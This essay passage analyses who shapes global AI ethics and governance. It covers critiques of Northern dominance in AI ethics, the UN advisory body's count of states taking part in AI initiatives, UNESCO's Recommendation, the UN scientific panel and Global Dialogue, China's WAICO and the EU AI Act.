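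Borrowing weakens the case for a worldwide consensus. If a Thai agency adapts a European text, the two documents are not independent evidence of shared values, and counting them separately partly counts one document twice. But borrowing doesn't prove that the principles were imposed. Drafters may copy a text because they agree with it, because copying saves time, or because foreign partners expect the usual terms. The Thai ministry kept the familiar principles and put competitiveness ahead of them, so it evidently felt free to change the list.

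### The charge of epistemic injustice

In a 2025 study of nearly 6,000 publications from 1960 to 2024, Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues accuse academic AI ethics of epistemic injustice. This means wronging people as knowers, for example by ignoring their knowledge or giving it less credit than it deserves. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), 44 of the 50 leading institutions by research output are in Europe or North America, including the research arms of Microsoft and IBM. Four are in Australia, two are in Asia, and none are in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East or North Africa.

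Safir and colleagues argue that experts in the Global North establish their authority partly by citing and collaborating with each other. Agreement on principles within such a network can look like agreement among everyone who knows the subject. People outside the network might notice what the principles leave out, but their objections don't reach the journals and committees where others would take them up, and translating more guidelines would not change that.

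Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, doubts that the people behind prestigious publications are defining a new world order, and remarks that "nobody put them in charge". If academic ethics has little effect on AI, being excluded from it does less harm. This is a fair warning against judging power by publications, but academic and research institutions issued 28 of the 116 documents in Ienca and Vayena's sample, so scholars do write a good share of the soft law.

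The publication counts neither prove nor disprove the charge. Rich universities produce more papers on most subjects, and unequal output doesn't mean that existing work is treated unfairly. The citation patterns are better evidence, but showing that readers give some authors too little credit would still require comparing similar papers from different places.

### The decolonial critique

Decolonial critics argue that AI and its ethics continue power relations from colonial rule, and that adding ubuntu to a list of principles would not be enough to change this. Gwagwa and colleagues point out that computer hardware contains Congolese cobalt and that companies train algorithms on African data, yet Africans have little say in the technology and a few rich countries get most of the wealth. European ethicists have interpreted justice to include correcting past wrongs and sharing the benefits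 of AI. Gwagwa and colleagues reply that such a principle needs instructions for including the people whose resources made the technology possible.

Guidelines also tend to take AI for granted. Roche and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no real suggestion that anyone should limit it. They cite the *AI Decolonial Manyfesto*, which rejects the language of "ethical" AI where it leaves inequalities of power unchanged. A cobalt miner could agree with all 11 principles and still object that nobody asked whether the mine should be there. Counting principles does not resolve this objection, because it concerns who owns and controls the technology.

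A principle written in the West can still protect people everywhere. Someone arrested because of a false facial recognition match needs a way to appeal, whether in Rio de Janeiro or Detroit. Gwagwa and colleagues report that African participants at United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia asked for human control of technology, a principle also found in many Western guidelines. The participants also wanted African countries to define their own values. Hongladarom and Bandasak think universal principles rest on the wish of many cultures to live and work together, not on a standard above all cultures. If so, people could agree on a principle for different reasons.

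This reply defends the principles but not the way a few countries came to write them. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, warns that non-Western countries may criticise existing ethics and regulation as colonialism by other means. Some would have good grounds, but a government that wants access to its citizens' data could use the same argument to dismiss privacy as a Western concern.

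The critique also becomes weaker when it treats "Western" and "African" values as two fixed sets. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) recommends ubuntu as a guide for collecting data but notes that cities, capitalism, global education and the media are shifting Africa towards individualism. *Glocalization of bioethics* reports a similar dispute in medical ethics. One scholar argued that people who resist Western ethics by looking for a common Asian identity impose the same uniformity they object to. Another argued that the West has no single set of values either. The article adds that problems with informed consent in developing countries often have practical causes and little to do with the idea being Western.

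Ienca and Vayena's regional comparison does not support the contrast between an individualist West and a communal rest of the world. Solidarity, a strongly communal principle, was more common in documents from Council of Europe members than in either of the other groups, though only ten of the 116 documents mentioned it.

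## Who takes part in making AI rules now?

Even if every region's guidelines listed the same principles, someone would still have to decide what those principles require. By 2020 some critics had turned their attention from the guidelines to the committees behind them. In *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, Gupta and Heath (2020) noted that the advisory group for Unicef's project on AI and children had no members from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, the regions with the highest concentrations of children and young adults. The Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from universities or research centres in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America. Gupta and Heath, who both worked at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, thought there were plenty of experts to invite and that many international organisations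 "seem not to be trying very hard".

Their example of this harm is Myanmar. In 2018 Facebook was slow to act on misinformation that led to human rights abuses there, and an assessment that the company paid for found that content rules that ignored the country's politics were partly to blame. The case shows that rules written far away can do damage, but these rules were Facebook's own, so a more diverse ethics council would have helped only if Facebook had listened to it.

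Png, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, centres the critique in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) on a "paradox of participation", in which organisations invite more people in but keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png credits the 2019 review with helping to make "inclusive AI governance" popular, but argues that inclusion is only the first step away from exclusion.

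Png proposes three roles for people and governments in the Global South. They can challenge institutions that exclude them, offer alternatives such as alliances between Southern states, and explain harms that outsiders would miss. For example, South Africa's smart identity card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race.

Citizens may have no say in AI rules even when their government helps make them. Png mentions that the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took legal action against the Kenyan government's digital identity system, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy and equality. A Kenyan delegate at an international meeting on AI would represent the government, not the groups that sued it. Civil society groups can attend some meetings themselves, but Png says the organisers often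 expect them to do so unpaid.

### Cooperation without shared values

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) is more optimistic. It argues that countries can agree on practical rules without agreeing on the values behind them. The philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". For example, Buddhism and Western philosophies differ over how important the individual is, but people in both traditions support human rights. One government might want human control of weapons because it values human dignity, and another because it fears that machines could escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

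ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think agreement matters most for military AI and for systems that companies develop in one region and sell in another, but that health care may need regional standards, so they do not want the same rules everywhere. They also blame much of the mistrust between China and the West on misunderstanding. Many Westerners believed that China was giving each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single social credit score, but the system was a collection of separate schemes. Chinese authorities were also thought to be indifferent to privacy, but in November 2019 they banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data.

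They consider an objection from the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that a rule acceptable to everyone may have very little content, and reply that a rule is more robust when people support it for several different reasons. This reply is persuasive for specific rules, but existing guidelines mostly agree only on general principles. The EU and Chinese texts, for instance, agree on privacy in general but not on police access to data, where a practical agreement would matter.

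Their argument also does little for the countries that Gupta and Heath had in mind. They focus on Europe, North America and East Asia because those regions already had the most influence, and leave the rest of the world to later research. One of their examples is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Although a treaty can succeed without shared values, it achieves much less if the countries that have the technology don't join.

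*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that India, Singapore and certain coalitions, though outside the usual group of countries, could be fairly important in preventing AI catastrophes. This is partly because Southern countries have long helped to design and use multilateral institutions.

### The UN's count of countries

The best figures on which governments take part come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body, which had 39 members from 33 countries according to the UN, counted how many of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN each of the 193 UN member states had joined. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

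| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The "others" in the last group include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 75 countries that had joined any initiative, 44 had joined only one or two.

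The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declaration of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)

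The advisory body describes them as a sample of prominent initiatives that span regions. The choice of sample partly determined the result, because only seven countries belong to the G7 and so no more than seven could have joined every initiative. The seven that did are the G7 members. The figure of 118 is more informative, since the OECD principles and some of the other initiatives were open to countries beyond their founders.

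But the count excludes UN texts, including a UNESCO recommendation that nearly every country has adopted and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It also excludes regional work, and a country gets no credit for an initiative just because the European Union or the African Union joined it. An African government that had helped to write a strategy for the whole continent could therefore still score zero. Countries that signed a declaration written by others do get credit, because the count measures endorsement in every case except the Council of Europe's drafting group.

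The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date "within months", but nobody appears to have repeated the count. A new count would have to include at least one large initiative led by China, described below. Including it could reduce the number of excluded countries without giving any of them more influence over the original seven initiatives.

### Wider membership

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest support of any text on the subject. All 193 member states adopted it that November. The United States was not a member then, having left at the end of 2018. The expert group that prepared the draft included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). Zeng was one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors.

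In the preamble, the member states ask for particular attention to low- and middle-income countries because the AI ethics debate has underrepresented them. They express concern about local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness in nearly the same words as the 2019 review. The countries missing from the debate thus helped to adopt a text that includes the complaint about their absence. The Recommendation guides governments in writing their own laws but is not legally binding.

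Regional and political blocs have produced their own texts. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy dates from July 2024, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists it with two white papers by the union's development agency. Ministers from the member states endorsed the strategy, which sets out plans but creates no legal duties. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a non-binding statement calling for the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

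In February 2026 India hosted the AI summit series that began at Bletchley Park, following Britain, South Korea and France. Research ICT Africa, a South African institute, credits the meeting with an agenda of "sovereignty and cooperation". The summits produce political declarations that are not legally binding. But the host strongly influences what governments discuss, and India had barely appeared in the counts of AI ethics guidelines.

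### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended. The advisory body had wanted the meeting held twice a year, but governments settled on once a year, for up to two days, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025.

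The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists their nationalities, which include Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. The United States and Germany have two members each. The panel is a much broader group than the issuers in the 2019 review, but its power is limited. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot tell governments what to do about the dangers it describes.

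Even so, the United States opposed it. When the General Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the members, the American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour.

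Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Members may serve in a personal capacity, but governments evidently still care which country they come from.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. These positions did not divide neatly between North and South, since Japan belongs to the G7 and Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 five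 months earlier.

The participants did share a demand for access to AI, which was also the theme on which the three scholars thought governments might make commitments. The emphasis makes sense given who took part, because people who can't get the technology have reason to worry about access before explainability. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

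Access also affects who can take part in governance. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting, Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and set standards. Without that capacity, a government may still depend on others to judge whether a system is safe, even if it attends every meeting. Song added that China was helping developing countries to build this capacity, a statement that partly served to promote Chinese policy.

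Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls to move from abstract ethics to implementation, but the Dialogue did not adopt any binding rules. Its next session is in New York in May 2027.

### China's organisation

China has also built an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models to the Global South. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

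Within a month nine more had joined. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. If the United States sends such letters, a small country that joins an AI body could lose access to American technology or goodwill, and having two forums to choose from may not give it more freedom.

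It is too early to tell how much say the other members will have. The agreement founds an organisation but does not set common rules for AI. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from the Central European think tank CEIAS, one contributor calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". Another, Veronika Blablová, warns against treating WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms, since development and closing the AI divide are a large part of its purpose. Many members may be joining for those reasons.

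### Rules that bind

The forums that include the most countries produce the weakest obligations. The UN's advisory body on AI counted 29 documents specifically about AI from the UN and related organisations, and none was binding. It also examined seven initiatives outside the UN. Only the Council of Europe's work led to a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it.

The European Union can enforce its AI Act against companies from anywhere in the world that offer AI systems in the EU, although only the European Parliament and the 27 member governments had a vote on it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers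 3%* (August 2026). A company may find it easier to change a model for everyone than to make a European version, in which case EU officials would also shape the models people use in countries such as Nigeria and Peru.

US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported the agreement, but no written statement released after the talks included it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped for this kind of narrow, practical agreement between governments that disagree about much else. It is unenforceable, and the other 191 UN members had no part in it.

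Companies make many of the decisions that users notice, as Facebook did in Myanmar. In a press release about the advisory body's report, the UN complained that AI development was "in the hands of a few multinational companies in a few countries". These companies' internal rules apply abroad even though no foreign government has agreed to them.

### Does writing guidelines bring influence?

The worry about the 2019 map was that the countries writing guidelines would later write the rules. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a guideline is more likely to achieve its purpose if it engages with existing law, makes specific recommendations, reaches many readers, provides for enforcement and monitoring, and includes plans for follow-up. These hypotheses were untested, but they help explain what happened next.

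The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* is the strongest example for those who worry that ethics guidelines shape later law. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that the group's work strongly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper, which set out options for a law, and the AI Act followed. But the Commission had appointed the 52 experts and already had the power to propose legislation. The guidelines influenced the law's content, but the EU could make the law because of its treaties and the size of its market.

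UNESCO's Recommendation has far more reach than the European guidelines had, but much less enforcement. Non-profits have a similar problem with enforcement. Schiff and colleagues found that non-profits' documents were among the most participatory, sometimes with hundreds of contributors from around the world, but that the non-profits often had to appeal to governments and companies to act. Some governments have taken up their ideas. Malta, for instance, announced that the Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, would guide its national strategy. Writing guidelines can spread ideas in this way, though Schiff and colleagues could not yet tell whether the borrowing would change much in practice.

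China's rise is harder to explain by who wrote the guidelines, because China supplied few or none of those in the two counts, yet 38 countries have joined the organisation it founded. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's push to lead AI governance would gain little support without China's impressive models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of them, Kimi K3, just before the Shanghai conference opened. China could also offer money. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) reported that Xi announced aid for developing countries at the conference.

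Guidelines therefore seem to give influence mainly to issuers that have another source of power, such as a large market, leading AI companies or the authority to pass laws. An African government without these would probably gain more from negotiating as part of a bloc or training people to test the systems it buys than from publishing another list of principles.
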